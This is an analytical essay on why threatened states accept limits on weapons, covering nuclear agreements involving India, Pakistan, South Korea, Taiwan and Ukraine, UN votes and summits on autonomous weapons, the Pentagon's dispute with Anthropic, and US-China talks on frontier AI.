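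In August 2026, General Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, offered an explanation for the claims. India had sent loitering munitions, drones that circle while they search for a target, to find Pakistani radars near the city of Sargodha. The New Indian Express's *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak's Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026) reported that one found no radar, ran low on fuel and came down on Kirana Hills. The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026) reported more cautiously that the munition "may have inadvertently" hit the site.

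Not everyone thought the accident was harmless. In Prokerala's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026), the former Indian diplomat K. P. Fabian said Pakistan might have mistaken the drone's path for a deliberate attack. Dhruv Katoch, a retired Indian general, accepted that India had not meant to hit the hills but thought the strike had alarmed the United States into taking an active interest in the war.

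If Chauhan is right, India did not break the agreement, which forbids only actions "aimed at" causing damage. It is also not publicly known whether Pakistan lists Kirana Hills as a nuclear site. But the incident exposes a gap in such promises, because when a munition searches for its own target, the other side can see where it lands but not what its operators intended.

India and Pakistan still exchanged their lists of nuclear installations on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after the fighting, as Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) confirmed. It was the 35th exchange in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

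A related pact, the 1991 agreement on military exercises and movements, is under more strain. In September 2026 India accused a Pakistani warship of breaching it after the ship collided with an Indian warship, according to Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026). Disputes over this agreement have many more chances to arise, because the two countries' warships meet at sea far more often than either country has reason to bomb a reactor.

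### South Korea and Taiwan under American protection

A security guarantee can replace a weapon if the threatened state trusts the guarantee. Taiwan began to explore nuclear weapons after China's first nuclear test in 1964. South Korea did the same in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 of the troops protecting it from the North.

The United States pressed both to stop. South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium, the material for a bomb, from used reactor fuel. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the whole relationship, including military support. South Korea ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and cancelled the plant in 1976. American troops stayed in the country, and American nuclear weapons remained there until 1991.

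Taiwan had less protection. It had ratified the NPT in 1970, but its secret nuclear weapons work continued. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan at the start of 1980, and the American law that replaced it provides for arms sales but doesn't commit the United States to fight. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been a CIA informant left for the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut down the research reactor at the centre of the programme. Pressure probably mattered more than protection, since Taiwan gave up its work when the American commitment to defend it was weaker than before.

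Monitoring was also less dangerous for South Korea and Taiwan than for Iraq in the 1990s. The IAEA inspected their nuclear sites, and the United States gathered its own intelligence. Both governments wanted to hide things from Washington, but they did not expect the Americans to use what they learned to plan an invasion.

Both restraints have held even when the rival was under no such restraint. China kept its nuclear weapons throughout. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, yet South Korea has not built one. In 2023 South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT, and the United States gave it a greater say in planning for nuclear war.

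NATO's guarantee did not keep Finland in the landmine ban. One difference from South Korea's case is that the United States made its support for South Korea depend on the restraint, while Finland's allies did not threaten to abandon it if it bought mines. A guarantee may therefore work best when the protector cares about the restraint and could withdraw its protection.

One weakness of this arrangement is that the protected state cannot control whether the protector keeps its word. When President Jimmy Carter planned to withdraw American ground forces from South Korea in the late 1970s, officials in Seoul hinted that they might again consider building nuclear weapons. Carter later suspended the plan.

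### Why Ukraine gave up Soviet warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had more than 4,500 nuclear weapons on its territory, the third-largest arsenal in the world. By May 1992 the short-range weapons had gone to Russia. About 1,900 strategic warheads for long-range missiles and bombers remained.

Fear of Russian control was at first a reason for Ukraine to give up the nuclear warheads on its territory. In July 1990, before independence, its parliament committed the country to non-nuclear status, partly because of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster. Lawfare's *Ukraine's Nuclear Moment* recounts the historian Mariana Budjeryn's finding that the independence movement also thought Ukraine could not be truly sovereign while weapons commanded by Moscow remained there. Moscow also commanded everything else labelled "strategic", which, according to the Arms Control Association's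 *Ukraine’s Nuclear Predicament and the Nonproliferation Regime*, included a rocket army, an air army and a large network of communications, intelligence and research facilities.

In 1992 and 1993, Ukraine was having second thoughts about disarmament, which the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, attributes to concern about Russia and about getting a fair deal. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) cites a 1993 poll in which 45.3% of Ukrainians preferred nuclear status and 35% disarmament. It argues that parliament acted under American threats of isolation and Russian threats to cut off oil and gas.

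The United States also offered aid for dismantling the weapons. Budjeryn (2022) argued that the NPT had an underrated influence on Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, because it defined which states could legitimately have nuclear weapons. A new country that wanted recognition and trade had good reason not to keep weapons that the treaty didn't allow it to have. Ukraine's parliament agreed to join the NPT in November 1994, and by 1996 all the warheads were in Russia.

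### What the Budapest Memorandum promised

On 5 December 1994, Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994) in Budapest. Its six short paragraphs commit the other three countries to much less than protecting Ukraine, although they are often described as a promise to do so.

| Subject | What Russia, Britain and the United States promised | What they did not promise |
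|---|---|---|
| Borders | To respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders | To defend or restore those borders |
| Force | Not to threaten or use it against Ukraine, except in self-defence or otherwise under the UN Charter | To fight a country that attacked Ukraine |
| Economic pressure | Not to use it to make Ukraine serve their interests | To make up for any damage |
| Nuclear weapons | Not to use them against Ukraine, with an exception for certain attacks, and to seek UN Security Council action if another state did | To act if the Security Council did not |
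| Disputes | To consult if questions arose about these commitments | To reach a decision or impose a penalty |

The promise to go to the Security Council applies only to aggression, or a threat of it, "in which nuclear weapons are used". Russia could also veto any Security Council action against itself.

According to Euromaidan Press (2014), Ukraine had asked for security guarantees, but none of the other countries was prepared to make a commitment like that of an alliance. The agreement's wording left room for confusion because the English title refers to "assurances", while the Russian and Ukrainian titles use the word for "guarantees", and all three texts are equally valid.

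When Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, it broke its promises to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force. Britain and the United States had never promised to defend Ukraine. Ukraine's restraint has outlasted the Russian promises that helped secure it, and the country still has no nuclear weapons.

### Could Ukraine have used the warheads?

Ukraine had the warheads on its land in 1991 but could not have launched the missiles, so it had no usable deterrent. King's College London notes that Russia held the codes for the weapons' electronic locks and the system for ordering a launch.

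Whether Ukraine could have gained control of the nuclear arsenal is disputed. *Ukraine's nukeless fate* refers to Western analysts who thought Ukraine could have broken the codes and taken over the arsenal within 12 to 18 months. The Belfer Center also concludes that Ukraine had the scientific and technical capacity to develop what it lacked relatively quickly.

Ukraine would have found it harder to keep an arsenal working than to unlock it. In Arms Control Today's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, Budjeryn explained that Russia was the only former Soviet republic with facilities to design and produce warheads. Ukraine would have had to build its own facilities as the old warheads aged, during an economic crisis and against the wishes of Washington and Moscow.

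A year or more of open work on the codes would also have given Russia a reason to attack and time to do it. We cannot know whether Ukraine would have got through that period safely, but if it had, nuclear weapons might have deterred the later invasions. Ukraine gave up a chance at a deterrent, which was worth something in negotiations but much less than a working arsenal.

### Comparing the cases

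The table compares the main terms of each restraint and the reasons for accepting it.

| Case | Did it bind the rival? | How could others check? | What replaced the weapon or activity? | Fear of the weapon itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Yes | Detection from abroad | Underground tests | Strong, because of fallout |
| Missile limits, 1972 | Yes | Satellites | Existing missiles, which could still retaliate | Present, but cost and rivalry mattered more |
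| India and Pakistan, 1988 | Yes | An attack would be obvious | Each country's own deterrent | Present, because of contamination |
| South Korea | Not in practice | IAEA and American intelligence | American alliance | Little sign of it |
| Taiwan | No | IAEA and American intelligence | American arms, without a firm promise of defence | Little sign of it |
| Ukraine | No | Removal of the warheads | Written assurances and aid | Strong at first, because of Chernobyl |

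The states did not need outside protection when their rival accepted the same limit and violations were easy to see. This fits the acceptance condition, under which a threat can make a state more willing to accept a restraint if the restraint also largely covers its rival. South Korea, Taiwan and Ukraine accepted restraints that did not limit their main rivals' arsenals, but in each case a major power pressed hard for them to accept.

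Fear of the weapon helped start some of these restraints, but it does not seem to have been enough alone. People had worried about fallout for years before the 1963 test ban, which still left out underground tests because they were hard to verify. In Ukraine, public opinion moved towards support for nuclear weapons once Russia looked more dangerous, despite the memory of Chernobyl.

The protections that states accepted in place of nuclear weapons varied greatly in quality. An American alliance, backed by troops stationed in the country, has so far protected South Korea. Ukraine relied partly on a promise from Russia, the country it had most reason to fear, and that promise would be least useful if Russia attacked.

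None of these states gave up a working weapon it relied on for survival. The Americans and Soviets kept their missiles, India and Pakistan kept their nuclear programmes, South Korea and Taiwan had not yet built a bomb, and Ukraine could not launch the weapons it had. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went further, since the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it, but by then their relations were improving quickly. The record therefore supports only the claim that threatened states have accepted restraints when they could keep some other means of deterring an attack or rely on another state's.

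### The proposals that failed

These cases don't show how often threatened states accept restraints, because agreements are easier to find than failed talks. A private offer that a rival turns down may leave no public record. A list of threatened states that gave up the bomb also omits Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea, which all faced enemies and built nuclear weapons.

Failures within the same rivalries help to correct for this. Mehmood recorded several in South Asia. In 1991 Pakistan proposed a conference with India, China, Russia and the United States on keeping the region free of nuclear weapons, and India rejected it. American hopes for a ban on making and testing these weapons ended in 1998, when India and Pakistan both tested them. The IAEA and the UN-linked Conference on Disarmament also failed to agree on a worldwide ban on attacking nuclear facilities, although India and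 Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's.

These examples involve different proposals between the same enemies. The proposals that failed would generally have required more than those that succeeded: an end to a weapons programme, protection for targets that one side wanted to threaten, or agreement among many more countries. Comparing failures with successes gives better evidence than listing successes alone, but the sample is small, and a proposal may fail for reasons unrelated to its terms, such as an election or a crisis.

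A list of treaties can also leave out restraints that worked for a time. From late 1958 until September 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty or any agreed inspections. The pause ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin.

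## How do threatened states treat limits on autonomous weapons and other military AI?

States are arguing over limits on autonomous weapons while their armies are still finding out what the weapons can do, whereas nuclear agreements mostly limited weapons that governments had already built and tested. Governments have made their positions known in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), in yearly votes at the United Nations and at several summits on military AI.

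### The talks in Geneva

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons since May 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft parts of an international instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be legally binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and repeatedly revised the draft, known as the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. More than 70 countries held that view a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

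Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons in early September 2026. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 parties, so this apparently included Russia and the United States. Agreeing on a definition requires little of a government, but negotiators need one before they can limit the weapons.

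Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day of the November 2026 review conference in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). After five days of talks, the parties gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. The parties will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only when the drafting ends.

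JURIST reported that the United States wanted voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Most of these seven are far from any likely invader, which fits the claim that restraint appeals to safe countries. But they also have few such weapons to give up, so safety may not be the reason they support a protocol.

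The number of states that support limits depends heavily on what that support commits them to. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The coalition's count of 98 states at the review conference included both those that supported binding rules and those that were only open to negotiating them. Only the roughly 70 states that endorsed the rolling text had accepted a particular draft as a starting point, and they had not agreed to be bound by it.

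### How threatened states voted at the United Nations

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Each resolution goes to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then to the full Assembly.

The table shows the committee vote for 2023 and the full General Assembly votes for 2024 and 2025. The 2023 positions come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, those for 2024 from Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), and those for 2025 from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). "Not opposed" means that a state neither voted against the resolution nor abstained, so it either voted yes or did not vote.

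| State | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Not opposed | Abstained | Not opposed |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| South Korea | Not opposed | Not opposed | Not opposed |
| India | Against | Abstained | Not opposed |
| Pakistan | Not opposed | Not opposed | Not opposed |
| Poland | Not opposed | Abstained | Abstained |
| Finland | Not opposed | Not opposed | Not opposed |
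| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Not opposed | Abstained | Not opposed |
| Armenia | Not opposed | Not opposed | Not opposed (co-sponsor) |
| United States | In favour | Not opposed | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| All states (for, against, abstained) | 164, 5, 8 | 166, 3, 15 | 164, 6, 7 |

The first eleven states in the table, from Ukraine to Armenia, all have a rival they might have to fight. Two of them voted against or abstained in 2023, seven in 2024 and two in 2025. Only about one in ten of all voting states did so in 2024, so that year's abstentions clustered among states that fear an attack. Romania, which borders Ukraine, also abstained.

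The cluster had mostly disappeared a year later, although Russia was no less dangerous to its neighbours. In 2025 the Baltic states were worried enough about Russia to give notice that they would leave the landmine ban.

A better explanation is that the resolutions asked for different things. The Baltic states abstained only in 2024, when the Assembly opened a new forum by setting up consultations in New York, outside the CCW. In 2023 the Assembly had requested a report from the UN Secretary-General. The 2025 resolution only encouraged further exchanges and called on CCW members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations".

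The three governments had good reason to be wary of a treaty negotiated in New York, because it could end up binding them and not Russia, as the landmine ban did. Nothing can pass in the CCW without Russia's consent, so a treaty negotiated there is more likely to cover Russia, although Russia could still decline to ratify it. The votes are consistent with this reasoning but do not prove that the governments followed it, and they probably also consulted their allies before voting.

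Poland abstained in both 2024 and 2025, so the choice of forum cannot explain its position. It may have objected to only part of the text. In the 2025 committee session, Poland and Lithuania both abstained on the opening paragraph but voted for at least five others, according to the official United Nations record.

The paragraph votes also make Ukraine's position less clear. Ukraine is not listed as voting for, voting against or abstaining on any of those six paragraphs, so it evidently did not take part. Its "not opposed" for 2025 may therefore mean only that it was absent. A government at war might skip a vote to avoid offending either the European states that want a treaty or the United States, which supplies it with weapons.

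India became less opposed to the resolution, the opposite of what one would expect from a state that fears attack. It voted against the resolution in 2023, abstained in 2024 and did not oppose it in 2025, a few months after fighting Pakistan with drones and missiles. In committee that autumn, India supported five of the six paragraphs and abstained on the other.

### Votes on military AI and nuclear command

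The Assembly also voted in 2025 on a resolution about military AI in general. The resolution did little more than arrange informal talks in Geneva, which the Netherlands described to the committee as three days of exchanges with no fixed goal, according to UN Transcripts. It passed by 167 votes to 5. Russia, Israel, the United States, Burundi and North Korea voted against it, while China, Poland and Ukraine did not oppose it. Three days of talks could hardly have weakened any state's defences, so the opponents may have worried about where the talks would lead or distrusted the UN as the host.

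Another resolution, which demanded human control over the systems that command nuclear weapons, passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine states with nuclear weapons voted against it: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Britain, France and the United States had already declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons, so their votes do not show that they plan to hand that control to machines. They may have objected to other states writing rules for their arsenals, or to other parts of the text.

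### Pakistan wants a ban and the United States does not

Fear of attack by a much stronger enemy next door has not made Pakistan refuse a ban on autonomous weapons. In 2013 it became the first country to call for one, and it has kept to that position. It supported all six paragraphs in the 2025 committee record.

The acceptance condition may explain this. India can spend far more on military technology, so Pakistan has reason to expect India to gain more from an unrestricted race. If a ban covered both countries, Pakistan might lose little (c) and gain a good deal from the limit on India (d). Pakistan would gain much less from the landmine ban, because mines are cheap and help the weaker side hold its border.

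Cuba has made a similar choice. Its representative told the First Committee in 2023 that Cuba keeps the right to use landmines because it has faced a hostile United States for six decades. But Cuba also co-sponsored the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Egypt defended the military use of mines by countries with long borders, then voted for the 2023 resolution and insisted that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill. All three governments want to keep a cheap defensive weapon while limiting an advanced one that their rivals would probably build first.

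Pakistan may also risk little by supporting a ban. It knows that the United States, Russia or India will probably prevent one, so it has never had to choose between a real treaty and its own programmes. Its interests could also change if software that lets a drone attack on its own becomes about as cheap as a mine, because autonomous weapons would then be useful to poorer armies too.

The United States has no neighbour likely to invade it, but it opposes binding rules. It does fear China's growing military capability, and it has promised to defend allies much closer to danger. It may also expect to stay ahead in the technology and see no reason to give up that lead.

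States with a technological lead do not always oppose limits, however. South Korea has an advanced arms industry and a dangerous neighbour, but it has not opposed any of the three UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. Israel also has both, and it moved from abstaining to voting against. Some major powers have not opposed the resolutions either, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, all of which are classed as major powers in Risse's studies.

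None of these explanations accounts for the change in the American vote. In 2023 the American representative supported the resolution but warned against any parallel process that would weaken the CCW's role. The 2025 resolution sent the work back to the CCW, as she had wanted, but the United States voted against it. It still supported six of the paragraphs in committee, so it probably objected mainly to what the resolution asked states to do. The United States was about as safe from invasion as in 2023 and was still a leader in AI, so the change of president is the most likely cause.

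Russia's case is simpler because its stated reasons have hardly changed. In 2023 its representative argued that autonomous weapons can help with defence and fighting terrorists, and that they may make fewer errors than a human operator. Russia opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium. It was already using large numbers of drones in Ukraine, so it had an immediate military reason to avoid restrictions, whether or not it felt threatened.

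### Why Ukraine wants more autonomy in its drones

Most small attack drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link to a pilot, who steers by watching live video. Russian jammers can break that link, often in the last few hundred metres, when the drone flies low and the signal is weakest. Software can solve this by locking on to a target the pilot has chosen and steering the drone the rest of the way.

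Autonomous navigation seems to make drones much more effective. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that it raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At those rates, an army would need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. The figures come from combat, not a controlled trial, so better crews or easier targets may explain part of the difference.

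Ukraine is also short of soldiers, and Russia has a much larger population to recruit from. A pilot usually steers one drone at a time, takes weeks to train and has to work within reach of Russian weapons. If drones could fly most of a mission themselves, each pilot could manage several at once, and new recruits would need less training.

As an alternative to autonomy, both armies steer drones through a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the aircraft and is immune to radio jamming. The cable keeps a person in control until impact, but it adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break. It also does not ease the shortage of pilots, because each drone still needs one.

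For Ukraine, how a treaty defines human control may therefore matter more than whether it contains a ban. In a typical strike of this kind, a person still picks the target, so the drone is not fully autonomous. A ban on machines that choose human targets would still allow these strikes, but a rule that an operator must be able to stop every attack until the last second would outlaw them wherever Russian jamming cuts the operator's link to the drone.

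Ukraine would benefit if Russia kept to the same limits, since Russia is adding similar software to its own drones. But Russia rejects any binding rules, so rival coverage (q) is close to zero for now. Ukraine is also already at war, so the chance of war (t) is 1, and it would be giving up a weapon it uses every day. Its abstention in 2024 is roughly what the acceptance condition predicts.

### The 2026 summit on responsible military AI

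Governments have also discussed military AI at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023 and South Korea the second in 2024. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a legally non-binding declaration of 20 principles, according to Reuters. Those countries affirmed that humans remain responsible for weapons that use AI, and they supported clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing.

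Ukraine and South Korea, which both have hostile armies on their borders, signed the principles, as did Britain, Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands. The United States and China, the two leading developers of AI, did not. If fear of invasion were the main obstacle to signing, we would expect nearly the reverse.

Signing was easy for Ukraine, though, because it already had good reasons to test its drones and keep commanders responsible for them. Its signature may also have pleased the European governments that help fund its defence. The refusals by the United States and China are hard to interpret too, because both had accepted such principles before. The United States endorsed the 2023 and 2024 declarations, and China endorsed the 2023 one.

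Overall support fell from about 60 countries at the 2024 summit to 35 in 2026. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, because governments do not want to restrict themselves while Russia and China move quickly. He also argued that the speed of the race made it more urgent to agree on responsible use. The 2026 principles were more concrete, which may have discouraged some governments that had been willing to sign a vaguer text.

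### Can threatened states accept rules of use but not bans?

Some supporters of regulation would respond that a threatened state's opposition to a ban is weak evidence of how it would treat milder limits. India, for example, accepted the CCW's rules on the use of mines but not the Ottawa ban. Many states now favour a similar mixture for autonomous weapons, banning those that no one can use lawfully and regulating the rest. Conference president Julien Thöni told AFP that the next two years of drafting should determine which weapons belong in each group.

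In 2023 the United States launched a voluntary declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. Endorsing states agreed, for example, to train the people who use such systems and to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Ukraine, Israel, South Korea and the Baltic states all endorsed it. Five of these six abstained on the 2024 UN resolution on autonomous weapons, so their caution about a possible treaty did not extend to every kind of limit.

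These rules mostly match what a competent army would do anyway. A weapon that behaves unpredictably can kill the soldiers who launch it, so some limits make a state's own forces safer, whoever the enemy is. In the acceptance condition, such a rule has a small c and a positive h. Threatened states have not yet faced a rule that would slow every strike, which would be a harder test.

A state can easily accept even a ban on autonomous weapons if the ban defines them narrowly enough. In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, China described the weapons of concern as ones that no human can stop after launch and that can learn to exceed human expectations, among other features. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China can support a ban on using it and still develop most of the autonomous systems its forces might need.

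Rules on how weapons are used are also difficult to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether their software waits for a person's approval before attacking. An army could change that setting between an inspection and a battle. A state that expects its rival to do this will value the rule less, although it might still follow it for the sake of its own soldiers.

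Some governments reject even rules that stop short of a ban. Russia has argued that international law needs no adaptation for autonomous weapons, and Israel and the United States voted against three days of informal talks on them. Offering rules in place of a ban may win over Poland or the Baltic states without persuading the countries whose participation those states most want.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

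An AI company can also try to limit how a military uses its models. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, asked the US government for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of defence work.

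Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current AI models were too unreliable to run autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. The company did not oppose them on principle. Its position combined fear of the technology itself with acceptance that a rival might make it necessary. A limit based on reliability could loosen as the models improve.

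Pentagon officials said they wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement. If that was true, the two sides disagreed mainly about who should set the limits, and less about the limits themselves. Competition with China probably made the department less patient, because an American supplier's restrictions bind American forces but not China's. However, the government would have had a reason to resist a contractor's veto even without a rival.

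The courts have reached different conclusions. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a similar designation, made under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

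The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This resembles the problem Coe and Vaynman found with inspections. A supplier that can make a model refuse forbidden tasks might also be able to make it fail during a war. The control that lets the company enforce its limit therefore also makes an army afraid to depend on the model. The government could reduce that risk by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers, but Anthropic would then find it harder to know whether anyone was breaking the limit.

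## Does rivalry stop governments from limiting the most advanced AI?

Most of the companies that build frontier AI are in the United States and China, and each government treats the other as its main rival. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to discuss the dangers of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had accepted an international limit on how capable a model may become.

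### What each government has proposed

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race*, its action plan for AI. The plan directed officials to remove rules that slow AI development, enforce export controls more strictly and counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that write AI rules. It also called for officials to test frontier models for national security risks. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

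In September 2026, President Donald Trump said he was reluctant to add AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When he met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen that November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

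China released its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* three days after the American plan. The Chinese plan called for risk testing, common safety standards, a central role for the UN, open-source software and help for poorer countries. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi suggested in Washington in September 2026 that the two countries work together to prevent the misuse of AI.

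Xi has spoken much more warmly of international rules than Trump has. But the Chinese plan would not cap computing power or pause training, and most of what China asked for would put little burden on its own developers.

### From the 2024 nuclear statement to the Shenzhen summit

In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was easy to accept because it had no means of verification and neither country had shown any wish to let a machine start a nuclear war. Officials from the two countries had held one round of AI talks in Geneva that May, but the talks then lapsed.

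Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart US-China talks on AI, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) noted that the first session took place in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the talks were part of that month's trade consultations.

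A few days later the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" because Trump dislikes the term AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

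The incident channel, like the 1963 hotline, doesn't limit what either side can build. Neither government has explained who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These details matter because a government that reports an accident may also reveal what its models can do.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The next session was due that month, but neither government seems to have announced one apart from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen.

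After that meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump said they had favoured minimum guardrails but had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

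The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the 2024 statement, which applied only to nuclear weapons. But the public evidence for it is weaker, because it comes from one American official's television interview rather than a joint text. The understanding also leaves each army to decide which actions count as major.

### How a lead changes the incentives

A country that is behind its rivals may be less willing to accept limits than one that is ahead, as China's nuclear policy shows. Trump has long wanted talks with Russia and China on reducing nuclear weapons, and China has consistently refused on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). At the three leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, China agreed only to a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no date set.

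Whether a follower gains from a limit depends on where the limit is set. Suppose the leader trains its largest models with 100 units of computing power and the follower uses 40.

| Limit | Effect on the leader | Effect on the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Each stays at its present level | Stops growing but keeps its lead | Stops growing and stays behind |
| Neither may exceed 100 | Stops growing | Can catch up |
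| Neither may exceed 40 | Has to cut back and loses its lead | Stops growing but draws level |

A follower should favor the second and third limits, and a leader the first. In the acceptance condition, a common ceiling makes the leader's loss (c) large, because the leader gives up an advantage it already has or soon would have. The ceiling also makes the follower's gain (d) large, because it stops the leader from pulling further ahead.

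Whether the leader favors a shared limit also depends on how long it expects to stay ahead. If it expects the follower to overtake it, a limit protects it from falling behind, but it has little reason to stop if it expects the gap to widen.

The gap between Chinese and American AI is now small by some measures. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), found a wider gap of six to seven months in hacking ability. Both studies compared released models, and the leading American companies have stronger unreleased ones.

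A lead of a few months can be used to argue for or against restraint. An American official might fear that even a short pause would let China take the lead, or might conclude that the lead is too small to be worth much risk. The leading country also usually encounters new dangers first, because its companies are the first to build the most capable systems.

### Does China want AI arms control because it is behind?

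Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, applied Colin Gray's case against arms control to AI. They argued that China favours limits partly because it is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down. The other reason they gave is that China intends to cheat, because the law would make American companies obey a treaty while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not.

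They recommended that the United States develop AI as fast as possible and deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea everything needed to build it, including chips, cloud computing, software and skilled people.

The claim about China's motive only partly fits what China has proposed. A government that wanted to stop the leader from advancing would ask for a cap on the most advanced AI, and the Chinese plan doesn't contain one. Dodge and Hochberg described the plan as consisting of cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks. Their better argument is that sharing technology helps whoever is behind. They compared the plan to Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that spread nuclear knowledge for civilian use, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. The comparison is a good reason to be careful about what American experts teach Chinese ones, but a weak objection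 to limiting both countries' largest models.

Even if China's motive is selfish, the United States might still gain. Selfish motives in the American Defense Department did not prevent the ABM Treaty of 1972.

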